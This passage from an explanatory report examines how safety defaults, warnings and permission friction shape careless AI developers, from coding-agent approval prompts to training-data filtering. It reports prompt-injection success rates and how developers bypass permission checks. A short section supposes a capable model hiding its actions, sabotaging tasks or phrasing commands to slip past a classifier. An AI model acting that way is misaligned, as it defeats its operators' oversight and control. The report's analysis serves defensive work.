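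The researchers randomly assigned programmers to the original or the changed library and asked them to create and store a key and to encrypt some text. The results cover the 53 who finished with usable answers. The warning appeared for 11 solutions, and the programmers made 8 of them (73%) secure. The group with the original library wrote 22 solutions that would have triggered the warning, and only one of those ended up secure. Among all working solutions, 50.7% were secure with the changed library and 26.9% with the original.

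That is a large effect from one message, but it rests on 11 warnings. The programmers were unpaid volunteers with almost 16 years of experience on average. The instructions also said that their users might have their devices seized and hacked, which gave them more reason to care than the salon company's engineers have. Everyone was seeing the warning for the first time, and the researchers left the effect of repetition to later work.

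Unlike a content filter, the warning also gave no false alarms. It flagged only methods that really are weak, so nobody learned to doubt it. The refusal test suggested earlier for fine-tuning libraries could come close to this if it printed a warning only when the model had become much worse at refusing.

### What repetition does to a warning

People often see security warnings in web browsers, and many are false alarms. A browser warns its user when it can't confirm a website's identity. The cause may be an attacker or a mistake by the site's owner in setting it up, and the user usually can't tell which.

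In August 2013 Google tested several versions of this warning on Chrome users. Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues report the results from 130,754 warnings in *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning*. People clicked through Chrome's standard warning 67.9% of the time, and through a copy of the Firefox browser's warning, also shown in Chrome, 56.1% of the time. Adding a picture of a policeman or a traffic light to the standard warning made almost no difference.

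Getting past the copy of Firefox's warning took two clicks, but 98% of people who made the first click also made the second, so the second click stopped very few people. The researchers suspected that the wording, layout or choice of default button deterred people instead. The real Firefox warning also had a third step, a pop-up with more technical information, where an earlier study found that about 15% of people turned back. So an extra step can deter some people if it gives them something to think about, but a bare "are you sure?" deters very few.

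People also stop noticing warnings over time. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) tracked responses to permission warnings over three weeks and found that people heeded them substantially less by the end. The drop was much smaller when the warnings kept changing in appearance. *Paying Attention to Notifications* (BYU Marriott School of Business, 2018), published by the researchers' university, put the gain from varying the warnings at 20 percent. A toolmaker could vary its warnings too, but showing fewer of them would probably help more.

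### How often do developers read permission prompts?

A coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. Because it can delete data or send it elsewhere, its makers have it ask permission before many actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the company's agent asks by default for approval of every file write and shell command. That can mean hundreds of decisions a day, so coding agents are a good place to study how heavy friction affects developers.

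According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), the company's users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most commands are harmless, so this doesn't prove that users approve them without reading. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed, so they do push back when they are paying attention.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Once in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. They caught about 17% of the commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts.

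Anthropic published this to justify replacing the prompts, so it had an interest in reporting a low number. The testers also worked in a prepared environment where they had nothing to lose, and people may be more careful with their employer's database. Still, a fall from 17% to 5% within a session fits the browser research well.

Developers describe themselves as more careful than that. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 107 more about permission requests. Almost half (47.7%) said they read requests carefully, a third that they skim them, and a fifth that they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the point of using an agent.

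Knowing about the danger doesn't seem to make developers more careful. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. Heavy users might both hear of more incidents and review less closely, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This is only an association based on self-reports, but it counts against the idea that explaining the risk would change how careless developers behave.

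Approval prompts are part of the problem because they often don't explain what a command will do. A review of approval designs, *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), found that most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on one line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code is in the file. That study collected 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 31 of them the prompt hadn't told the user what the command would do, and in 80 the user had turned on automatic approval.

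### When friction makes people switch the protection off

Many developers bypass permission prompts. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks off, and that 62% of users have at some point either used that mode or told the program not to ask again about shell commands. Others write rules that approve a whole class of commands. A rule that allows any command starting with `python` is very broad, since a Python program can do nearly everything the user can.

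Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, found the same pattern at OpenAI, where a sizable minority of internal users of Codex, the company's coding agent, had allowed every command beginning with `python`. They argue that approval prompts make people less safe by pushing them to adopt rules like this or remove all restrictions.

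Anthropic's figures allow an estimate of how much protection the prompts gave. If developers keep them on in 75% of sessions and, like the paid testers, catch 13.6% of dangerous commands there, the prompts would stop about 10% of all dangerous commands. A protection that relies on someone's attention every time can therefore stop few dangerous commands even when developers leave it on in most sessions.

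Anthropic's replacement is a classifier that checks each action and blocks risky ones. It became the default on several plans in August 2026. In the same experiment, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. At that rate in real use, it would stop more of them than the prompts did even if developers kept it on in only 12% of sessions. Anthropic chose the commands and built the classifier, so 89% is probably optimistic, but the classifier would still stop more than the prompts did even if the true rate were much lower.

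### Blocking a leaked key

GitHub uses friction much more sparingly. Programs often contain secret keys, which work like passwords for other services. If the salon engineers published code containing the key to their hosting account, anyone who copied the key could run up bills in the company's name.

GitHub's push protection checks code for keys as the developer uploads it. When it recognises a key, it stops the upload and shows the developer what kind of key it found, where it is and how to remove it (GitHub, *Push protection is generally available and free for all public repositories*, 2023). To upload the code anyway, the developer must give a reason, such as that the key is only for testing. GitHub blocks only the kinds of key that it can identify with few false alarms.

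GitHub's push protection began as a beta in April 2022. By the time it became free for public repositories in May 2023, it had prevented nearly 17,000 leaks, according to SC Media's *GitHub strengthens public code repository security with push protection*. Developers still had to turn it on. GitHub's *Keeping secrets out of public repositories* (2024) reports that the company detected over a million leaked secrets in public code in the first eight weeks of 2024. GitHub then began switching the protection on for everyone who uploads to a public repository.

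That is roughly 1,300 prevented leaks a month, compared with about 500,000 actual ones. The counts cover different periods and different code, so the exact ratio isn't meaningful, but the opt-in version evidently reached very few of the people who were leaking keys. This is more evidence that *a*, the share of developers who add a protection unprompted, is low.

The 17,000 blocks can't show how well the default has worked since. Judging that would require knowing what share of blocks developers override and whether leaks fell. GitHub collects the data on overrides. Its *Enhanced push protection features for developers and organizations* describes a page that shows each organisation how many secrets the check blocked and how many its developers let through. For leaks, the total is a poor guide because it grows with GitHub. A fairer test would compare leaks of the kinds of key that GitHub blocks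 with leaks of the kinds it doesn't, before and after the change.

For AI tools, it matters whether a protection stays on after a developer bypasses it once. GitHub's push protection does, and in Help Net Security's *GitHub push protection now on by default for public repositories*, GitHub's staff advise people to leave it on and make exceptions as needed. By contrast, developers who set `weights_only=False` in PyTorch may lose its protection for every file the program opens afterwards.

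The other is that nobody may read the reason a developer gives for an override. GitHub's *About push protection* says that the version every user gets by default raises no alert after an override unless the repository also has its own protection switched on. The salon engineers would therefore benefit from the pause and the explanation, while a larger company with repository-level protection also gets a record that somebody can follow up.

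### Forms in front of models

Hugging Face lets a model's maker gate access to its files. Developers have to log in, agree to share their contact details and often accept a licence. The maker can approve requests automatically or one at a time. Meta has used these gates for its Llama models and Google for Gemma.

An access gate does little for the salon engineers, even if they read every word of the terms. They promise not to misuse the model, which they never intended to do, and then get the same model with no filter attached.

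Developers may never see a model's access gate. The fine-tuning tool Unsloth publishes its own ungated copies of Llama models, and its starter notebooks load those. Ollama downloads Llama with one command and no form, so most of the Llama models that SentinelLABS found on exposed servers were probably downloaded without anyone accepting Meta's terms on Hugging Face. These developers did not have to evade the gate, because the tutorials they followed already used an ungated source.

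People who want to evade a gate rarely have to wait long. In February 2023 Meta offered the first LLaMA model only to researchers who applied, and within about a week someone had posted the files publicly.

It is hard to tell how many careless developers pick an ungated copy because the form annoyed them. Comparing download counts for Meta's version and Unsloth's would mix those people with everyone who ran the notebook, and would miss developers who gave up on Llama and took an ungated model from another maker.

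A gate gives the maker a list of email addresses, which a default does not. Meta can't update a model that is already on a developer's disk, but it could email everyone who had filled in the form to say that a safer version was out or that the chat template had a fault. The email would reach only people who came through the gate, and the earlier evidence on reminders suggests that few of them would act.

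### Applications to loosen a hosted filter

Making developers wait works better on a hosted service, because they can't download a copy elsewhere. Azure's filter is the clearest example. A team annoyed by it can loosen it in the settings immediately but has to apply to Microsoft to remove it. Many teams will presumably loosen it, find that this solves their problem and never apply, so the requirement keeps the filter on without Microsoft having to review a request.

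This is difficult to confirm from outside, because a team that opens the form and gives up leaves no public trace. Some annoyed customers also leave, and a team could switch to a newer Gemini model, where the adjustable filters are already off.

### Flags named to sound dangerous

Some toolmakers give the unsafe option an alarming name. Claude Code has `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls unsafe in most situations. OpenAI's documentation for Codex lists a setting called `danger-full-access` and a flag called `--dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox`.

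A quarter of Claude Code sessions start with permission checks off, even though the flag that turns them off is called `--dangerously-skip-permissions`. The name may still deter some developers, and the share might be higher if the flag were called `--fast`. Finding out would require a trial that compares two names.

The effect probably wears off quickly. People type a long flag once, then save it in a script or settings file, where it keeps working silently. Codex also accepts `--yolo` as a short form, which makes the long one less of a deterrent. Trębacz et al. found a colleague's settings file that always allowed Codex to launch itself that way.

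An ugly name may help the next reader more than the person who types it. If one of the salon engineers copies a start command from a forum and the other reviews it, the reviewer needs no expertise to ask about the word "dangerously", whereas nothing in `weights_only=False` would prompt a question.

### What friction costs

Friction mostly interrupts people who are doing nothing wrong. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with a sample of 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. Manual approval would have made 720 of them wait for a person. An automatic reviewer refused 7 of those 720, and in 4 of the 7 cases Codex found a safer way to continue by itself. If the reviewer was right, manual approval would have interrupted people about a hundred times for each action worth stopping.

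The interruptions also hold up work for longer than the seconds it takes to click. An agent that needs permission every few minutes can't work overnight. A team waiting for Microsoft to approve a change may have to delay a launch, even if it has a good reason for the change, as a publisher of crime fiction would.

Licence checks and permission rules take the most work per developer in small teams. A bank can have one lawyer read a model's licence on behalf of five hundred engineers, and one administrator can set the permission rules for all of them. The salon company has two engineers, who would have to do both jobs themselves. If their server fetches a gated model each time it starts, it also needs an access token from someone's Hugging Face account, and the chatbot may fail to start after that person leaves. The ungated copy is therefore often the sensible choice for a small team.

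Frequent warnings also leave developers less attention for rarer ones. As Anthropic's testers showed, a developer who has approved fifty harmless commands is in a poor state to judge the fifty-first. If an AI tool asked the salon engineers for confirmation every time its filter blocked a message, they would get used to confirming, and would confirm a request to turn the filter off just as quickly.

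### When friction adds something

Friction seems worthwhile when the act is rare and hard to undo, and when the developer has information the tool lacks. GitHub's check meets all of these conditions. Few uploads contain a key, a published key is no longer secret, and only the developer knows whether the key is live or a dummy for testing. No default could determine this, so it makes sense to stop the upload and ask the developer.

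People do seem to pay more attention to unusual requests. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully than others. Claude Code's new default takes advantage of this by using a classifier to let routine actions go ahead without a prompt. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually finds a safer way or asks the developer about it. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the program goes back to manual approval.

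The salon's server could add friction in a similar way, once, when somebody tries to turn off its safety classifier. It could offer the narrower fix suggested earlier, which disables only the category behind most of the blocked messages, and require a longer command to remove the classifier entirely. Suppose, with invented figures, that 40 of every 100 careless developers would otherwise remove the classifier, and that half of them accept the narrower fix, which keeps 90% of the protection. The group would then have 78% of the protection it would get if everyone kept the classifier, instead of 60%.

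This depends on the classifier already running. An ordinary vLLM installation has no content filter, so the salon engineers would never see a warning about turning one off.

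## Which harms would safer defaults prevent, and which would they miss?

Suppose vLLM ran a content filter by default and the salon company's engineers left it on. The filter would block many requests for phishing emails, but it would not stop a visitor from getting the chatbot to cancel every Saturday appointment.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) divides technical safeguards into those that prevent misuse and those that prevent malfunctions, or at least limit the damage from them. Careless developers mainly cause malfunctions, but they also make it easier for other people to misuse AI, for instance by releasing an unfiltered chatbot that a scammer finds.

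### Accidents and the defaults that would act on them

| Accident | Default that would act on it | What it would still miss |
|---|---|---|
| A public chatbot gives dangerous advice | A small classifier in the inference server, with a ready-made reply that includes a helpline | Replies that fit no hazard category, such as opening hours sent to a teenager who mentions self-harm |
| A fine-tuned model has lost its refusals | A short round of refusal examples at the end of training, then a test | Wider changes in behaviour, like those that followed training on insecure code |
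| An agent has more access than it needs | Read-only access until the developer grants more | Harm done with access that the job requires |
| Strangers use an exposed server | A password that the server creates when somebody opens it to other machines | Misuse by visitors to the website |
| A chatbot invents a refund policy | None of the defaults covered so far | All of it |

A model that loses its refusals during fine-tuning can later give dangerous advice. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) explains that the company had outside testers probe its open-weight Inkling models on suicide, self-harm and eating disorders before release. Those results apply to the published model. If the salon engineers fine-tuned it on their tickets, they would be running a model that nobody had tested. In *Beyond the Binary*, a report from a Brussels think tank, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel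 (2025) warn that standard evaluations often miss the safety that a model loses this way. A refusal test built into the fine-tuning library would run at the point where the maker's own testing stops being reliable.

Giving an agent too much access becomes dangerous when someone else can steer it. Bengio and colleagues report that, according to figures from AI developers, attackers who get ten tries at overriding a model's instructions still succeed about half the time. If each try had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 7%, and a public chatbot gives strangers far more than ten tries.

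An engineer in a hurry would probably connect a hair salon's booking bot with the website's access key, which gives full access. With a read-only default, a visitor who fooled the bot could only learn which slots were free. But customers want to reschedule appointments, so the engineer would soon grant more access, and the next step up might be full control. A better design would have a middle option that lets the bot change only the booking of the customer it is talking to.

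### Do these defaults stop deliberate misuse?

Default filters and system prompts don't stop a hostile developer who runs an open-weight model. People can also strip the refusals from open models, as CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains. A hosted service's fixed filters and application forms hinder a hostile developer, but only until the developer switches to an open model.

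Many people who misuse AI aren't developers, though. A scammer who wants one convincing message may try the nearest chatbot. If that chatbot is the salon's, a default-on filter in its server would block the request. How much this helps depends on how many scammers then give up rather than find another chatbot.

For the most dangerous abilities, a maker's main remaining choice is whether to publish the model's parameters. In a July 2026 letter, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, urged policymakers not to ban open-weight models. They argued that defenders need models comparable to the attackers' and that openness helps people find and fix weaknesses. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that open models seemed at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop as easier. Both sides have money at stake, since NVIDIA sells the chips that run open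 models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

### What if the model acts against its operator?

A capable model might also do things that the people running it don't want, such as hiding its actions or sabotaging a task. Thinking Machines had Apollo Research, a safety testing organisation, check Inkling for scheming, sabotage and awareness of being tested.

Content filters do little to reduce this risk, because the harmful step could be an ordinary-looking command. Limits on access help most, because a key without permission to delete the client database prevents the deletion whether the model misread a request, was tricked or was pursuing its own goal.

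But toolmakers designed these limits mostly to prevent accidents. Anthropic, for example, chose the dangerous commands it used to test Claude Code's classifier, and a model trying to avoid detection might phrase its commands differently. A capable model might also find a gap in its restrictions that no accident would expose.

Careless developers matter more for harms that come from a model's own bad tendencies than for deliberate misuse. A model like this could do harm without any hostile person involved if an operator gave it broad access without thinking. If such models become common, good access defaults could prevent more serious harm than any content filter.

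### A worked example of the hostile minority

How much a default reduces total risk depends on how the risk is spread across developers. In an invented example, 20 out of 100 developers seek protection, 75 are careless and 5 are hostile.

1. **Opt-in.** All 20 seekers add the protection, and so do 10% of the careless developers, which is 7.5. That leaves 72.5 unprotected, of whom 67.5 are careless and 5 are hostile.
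2. **Default-on.** The seekers stay protected, and 80% of the careless developers, or 60, keep the default. That leaves 20 unprotected, of whom 15 are careless and 5 are hostile.
3. **Equal risk.** If each unprotected developer carries one unit of risk and protected developers carry none, total risk falls from 72.5 to 20, a drop of 72%.
4. **Unequal risk.** If each hostile developer carries 100 units, the hostile group contributes 500 under both arrangements. Total risk falls from 567.5 to 515, a drop of about 9%.

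In both cases the default removes 52.5 units of risk, all from accidents by careless developers. When hostile developers are very dangerous, those accidents are a small part of the total risk.

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Drop in risk if hostile developers carry equal risk | Drop if they carry 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 72% | 9% |
| Half of careless developers keep the default | 41% | 5% |
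| All careless developers keep it | 93% | 12% |
| The protection prevents only half the harm | 30% | 5% |
| 1 developer in 100 is hostile and 79 are careless | 77% | 32% |

How much safer defaults reduce total harm depends most on how risky a hostile developer is compared with a careless one. With everything else fixed, harm falls by 72% if the two are equally risky, 45% if the hostile developer is 10 times as risky, and 9% if 100 times. The share of developers who keep the default matters a lot when the risks are equal, but very little when hostile developers account for most of the total risk. The number of hostile developers also matters, because their total risk is that number multiplied by the risk from each one.

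This relative risk varies with the kind of harm, so a single value for AI in general makes little sense. Sexual deepfakes are at the high end. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis by the research company Graphika, which found that 34 providers of non-consensual intimate images drew over 24 million visitors in September 2023, or about 700,000 per provider. The salon's chatbot, at 100 messages a day, handles about 3,000 messages a month, nearly all harmless. One hostile developer in the deepfake market could easily do thousands of times as much harm as the salon company.

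Bad advice to a distressed teenager is probably near the low end, because ordinary companies run most of the chatbots she is likely to use. Harm from agents with too much access is probably near the low end too. For these harms the 72% figure is closer to the truth, if the invented retention figure is anywhere near right.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A model maker could also protect people by never teaching the model the dangerous subject. A model learns most of what it knows from an enormous collection of text during pretraining, the stage before safety training. Data filtering removes text on the dangerous subject from that collection. Every developer who downloads the model gets the filtered version, and no setting turns the filtering off.

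Keeping a model from learning an ability may last longer than training it to refuse. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, describes an argument that safety training often adds a "wrapper" that suppresses abilities without removing them. Later training can wear through the wrapper, but it can't as easily give the model an ability it never learned.

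*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested data filtering by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. The filtering was meant to keep the models from learning information related to biological weapons. A program flagged documents containing at least two words from a list of warning terms. In one version, it removed every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining documents. In another, a classifier rechecked some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

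The researchers measured the result with questions on harmless facts that stand in for the dangerous ones. They first had to clean up the standard test, because always picking the longest answer scored 46% on its four-choice questions. On the version where models rated each answer without seeing the others, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects didn't fall noticeably.

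The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by training the models on 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after pretraining.

The researchers also trained the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, much as a company might fine-tune on its own documents. This experiment is less dramatic but matters more for careless developers. The filtered models gained no dangerous knowledge, while circuit breaking, a method that scrambles how a finished model processes a harmful subject, quickly stopped working under the same training. So fine-tuning on eighteen thousand support tickets might weaken a model's refusals but probably wouldn't teach it the missing biology. Nearly all careless developers would keep the protection from filtering, which none of them could have added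 themselves.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases from training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. On medical text, their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With whole documents removed, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging because the models people worry about are far larger.

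The filtered models didn't indicate when they lacked knowledge of a subject. Asked about bone cysts, one replied that they were a type of bacteria. A maker would therefore still have to train the model to refuse questions on the missing subject. Rathi and Radford found that this worked better after word-level filtering, with the model refusing medical questions at twice the rate of an unfiltered one. But fine-tuning can undo this refusal training. The salon's model might then give confident but false answers about a filtered subject, which would be useful if the subject were weapons but harmful if it were allergic reactions to hair dye.

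### Doubts about data filtering

The newest doubt comes from protein models. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Filtering made the models worse on viral proteins and barely affected their performance on other proteins, and again larger models lost more performance on the viral ones. But fine-tuning on the removed data restored the lost performance for at most about 80 dollars of computing time, even in the largest model. The team estimates that undoing the protection in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than 100 dollars.

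Both estimates assume that the person already has suitable data and knows how to train a model. O'Brien and colleagues expected the data to be the main obstacle, and note that even their harmless test material and its questions cost over 200,000 dollars to make. How well filtering hinders a hostile developer therefore depends on how hard the missing material is to collect, which will vary by subject. The 80 dollars hardly matters for careless developers, because they aren't trying to restore what filtering removed.

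The protection also weakens if the model can look things up. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models passages containing the answers, the models did well on the questions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists online search tools as a way for a model to gain abilities it never learned. A careless developer might add web search for ordinary reasons and remove part of the protection without knowing it existed. The loss may be small if a person could have done the same search without the model.

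Filtering training data seems to work for specialised knowledge but not for general behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tested models from another group that had filtered harmful and toxic text out of the training data. These models didn't consistently resist tampering better than unfiltered ones. Their explanation is that a precise scientific fact appears in few documents, while insulting someone or going along with a bad request needs no special knowledge. Bengio and colleagues similarly distinguish complex harms, such as helping with weapons, from simple ones, such as offensive text.

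Most of the salon's risks come from abilities that are hard to remove from a model without losing useful ones. A phishing email is a polite business letter with a false purpose, so to prevent it a maker would have to remove much of the model's ability to do ordinary writing. Coding raises a similar problem because, as Bengio and colleagues note, strong coding skills are useful both to honest customers and for attacks on computer systems.

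All this evidence comes from models much smaller than the best open ones. Model makers filter some pretraining data, but according to O'Brien and colleagues, none had given precise details of what they removed or how they checked the result. Thinking Machines calls filtering data to remove dangerous abilities "an active research question rather than an established solution".

### Image and video models

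Image generators offer evidence from real use. Stability AI trained the first Stable Diffusion models, released from August 2022, on web pictures that included adult content. It filtered out adult pictures for version 2.0 that November. Users complained, and the company appears to have dropped the filtering for SDXL in July 2023, although the SDXL technical report doesn't discuss it.

Kamachee and colleagues compared the three generations on Civitai, a site where people share modified versions of image models. They used the number of versions tagged as adult as a rough sign of how often people use a model to make abusive pictures.

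| Model | Adult content filtered from training data | Adult versions on Civitai | Adult versions per 100 ordinary ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | No | 37,075 | 49 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x | Yes | 186 | 20 |
| SDXL | Apparently not | 19,015 | 69 |

Much of the fall from 37,075 to 186 reflects how few people wanted 2.x for anything. The ratios imply that people made about 930 ordinary versions of it, compared with about 76,000 of 1.x. The adult share fell by a more modest 60%. The filtering may itself have caused some of the unpopularity, but Reddit users also complained that 2.0 was poor at depicting celebrities and imitating artists, which points to other changes as well. Kamachee and colleagues claim only an association and mention the model's design and users' preferences as alternative explanations.

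The counts don't show whether people made fewer abusive pictures overall, since anyone unhappy with 2.0 could keep using 1.x. Kamachee and colleagues argue that imperfect obstacles still reduce harm, while critics consider such measures pointless once an unfiltered model is available. Kamachee and colleagues cite research finding that removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%. The comparison is imperfect because people who can't find a pirated film can buy it, while somebody who wants an abusive picture of a classmate has no legal substitute and may look harder. But many people who make such pictures are teenagers with little technical skill, who are the most likely to give up.

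A developer's claim to have filtered its training data may mean little without details. Alibaba reported scoring all the training data for its Wan 2.1 video model and filtering out inappropriate content. Yet in late 2025, Wan models accounted for 40% of search hits for video models in the adult Reddit forums that Kamachee and colleagues searched, compared with 16% in ordinary ones. Alibaba didn't answer the researchers' questions about how the filter worked.

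Filtering works less well against the most serious abuse. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) examined whether developers could prevent models from generating this material by removing all pictures of children from the training data. It concluded that current filtering methods give closed models limited protection and open models none. They also make models worse at generating ordinary pictures of children, which would hinder a children's publisher without stopping a determined abuser.

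### Do defaults breed false confidence?

A developer who knows that a filter is running may stop worrying about safety. A team relying on Stable Diffusion's bundled filter might have wrongly stopped worrying about gore, and a careless developer who reads that Alibaba filtered its training data might think no further safety work is needed. There is little direct evidence on whether AI developers do less checking of their own when a protection is on by default.

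False confidence does harm only when it replaces a precaution that someone would have taken. Careless developers weren't checking anything, so the people to worry about are the 20 seekers in the worked example. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a seeker's own protection prevents 90% of harm, the default prevents 50%, and risks are equal. Switching to the default then prevents 26 units of harm among careless developers. Even if every seeker gave up their own protection and relied on the default, that would add only 8 units.

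The result can reverse when the default prevents little of a harm. If it prevents only 5%, the gain among careless developers shrinks to about 2.6 units, while each seeker who relies on the default loses 0.85. The default would then do more harm than good if more than about 15% of the seekers relied on it. A content filter on an agent is a plausible case, because it covers few harmful actions and a team might still describe the agent as "protected". Toolmakers could reduce the risk by listing what a filter does not check in the same place that developers see it is on.

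Defenders of defaults also argue that protecting the careless majority frees attention for hostile developers. In the worked example, 5 of the 72.5 unprotected developers are hostile under opt-in, or about one in 14. Under default-on, 5 of 20 are hostile, or one in four. An investigator at a hosting company who checked unprotected accounts at random would therefore find a hostile one more than three times as often. Turning off a protection also takes a deliberate act, whereas a developer could fail to add one for many reasons. Kamachee and colleagues similarly argue that safety measures allow laws to target people who deliberately get around them.

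This works only where someone can see that the protection has been switched off. A hosting company can, but no outsider can check a model running on a private computer. Three of every four unprotected developers would still be careless rather than hostile, and some of them would have switched off a filter because it kept blocking their customers. The engineers who build defaults are also rarely the people who investigate abuse, so a company would have to decide to move the time and money it saved into investigations.

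## Who sets the defaults, and what pushes them towards or away from safety?

The salon company's engineers inherited nearly all their settings from the company that made the model, the maintainers of the fine-tuning library and the inference server, and the site they downloaded from. If they had used a cloud platform instead, it would have set defaults too. In each of these four groups, a few organisations reach a very large number of developers.

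Model making is the easiest level to count. Three model families were the most common on the exposed servers that SentinelLABS scanned. According to *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, an article on the Bulgarian news site Actualno, the research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 models from nine leading Chinese AI companies over recent years, an average of about 95 each. One company's decision about its chat template could therefore affect dozens of models.

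Ownership of the tools is also concentrated. Hugging Face runs the best-known site for sharing open models and maintains the transformers and TRL libraries. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* reports that NVIDIA is expected to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. NVIDIA already publishes its own open models and safety classifiers. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit, hosts the open-source projects PyTorch and vLLM. These facts don't show what share of developers each organisation reaches, but persuading perhaps twenty organisations would change the defaults most careless developers get.

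| Who sets the default | What a safer default could bring them | What it could cost them |
|---|---|---|
| Model makers | Better safety scores, fewer scandals | Complaints about false refusals, users lost to rival models |
| Library maintainers | Fewer embarrassing findings about exposed servers | Slower software, bug reports, disputes about what to block |
| Model-sharing sites | Trust in the files people download | Checking a huge number of uploads |
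| Cloud platforms | Business customers who want a filter and a contract | Computing costs, customers who leave over blocked requests |

### What model makers get credit for

Model makers care about public rankings, and some rankings now measure safety. On 1 December 2026 the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched a safety index, described in its *Toward a safer future* (2026). The index combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, giving more weight to refusals. A model that refused as many harmless requests as Llama 2 did with Meta's old prompt would lose points, so the index rewards model makers for avoiding the false refusals that lead careless developers to remove a protection.

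Artificial Analysis's safety score doesn't reward developers for shipping a filter with an open model, though. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their makers' own services, where the provider's filters can add to the score, but it runs open models locally without safety classifiers to simulate a motivated attacker, who would remove them anyway. If Alibaba shipped Qwen3Guard already connected to its next Qwen model, the salon's chatbot would be safer, but Alibaba's score would stay the same. Spending the same money on stronger safety training would raise the score, although the salon's fine-tuning might then undo the benefit. A second score, based on testing each model in its default installation, would fix this.

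Rankings can also embarrass companies. Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, publishes the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of 17 safety benchmarks. One measures how often hidden instructions in a document or web page take control of a model. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that, within 15 attacks, such instructions succeeded 94.3% of the time against an open NVIDIA model, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, and 2.3% of the time against Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder, said that companies hosting an open model themselves want to know that "by default, it has reasonable alignment built in". But companies that check a tracker before choosing a model are probably careful already, so the salon engineers would benefit only if the bad publicity led NVIDIA to improve its next model.

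So far, makers of open models seem to face little pressure towards safety. SemiAnalysis found published safety test results for only 3.6% of the 857 Chinese models, or about 31. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* says that private companies currently have limited incentive to develop robust safeguards for open models. Part of the reason is that a company that gives its model away has less revenue to spend on safeguards. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) proposes that the American government promise to pay laboratories for open models that meet set criteria for performance and safety, which he thinks would cost tens of billions of dollars. If those criteria covered the state of a model after an ordinary install, the payment would directly reward safe defaults.

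### Why a library might leave safety to the application

Volunteers maintain many open-source AI tools, and companies pay engineers to work on some of the larger ones. Both groups have good reasons not to filter content. The same copy of vLLM might serve a children's tutor, translate patents overnight or run a laboratory's experiments, and the software can't detect which. Developers also tend to compare inference servers by speed, and a classifier uses computing time that could go to producing replies.

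A default filter also creates support work. Suppose, with invented figures, that 50,000 vLLM servers each handle 1,000 requests a day and the filter wrongly blocks 1% of those requests, or 500,000 a day. If one in 100,000 of these false refusals led to a bug report, the maintainers would receive five complaints a day. Many would be disputes about what counts as harmful, which a maintainer who specialises in memory management is not particularly qualified to settle.

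Mazin Gilbert directs the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation. In Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*, he says the business that deploys a system is responsible for dealing with its vulnerabilities. He was talking about security, but many maintainers would probably say the same about harmful replies.

PyTorch's maintainers did accept responsibility when they changed `torch.load`, because their own function was running an attacker's program and they were best placed to fix it. Harmful text, by contrast, comes from the model, and the library only passes it on. Leaving that problem to application developers is sensible when one of them is working on safety, but the two engineers who build the salon company's application have never discussed it.

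### Hosts, clouds and who pays when something goes wrong

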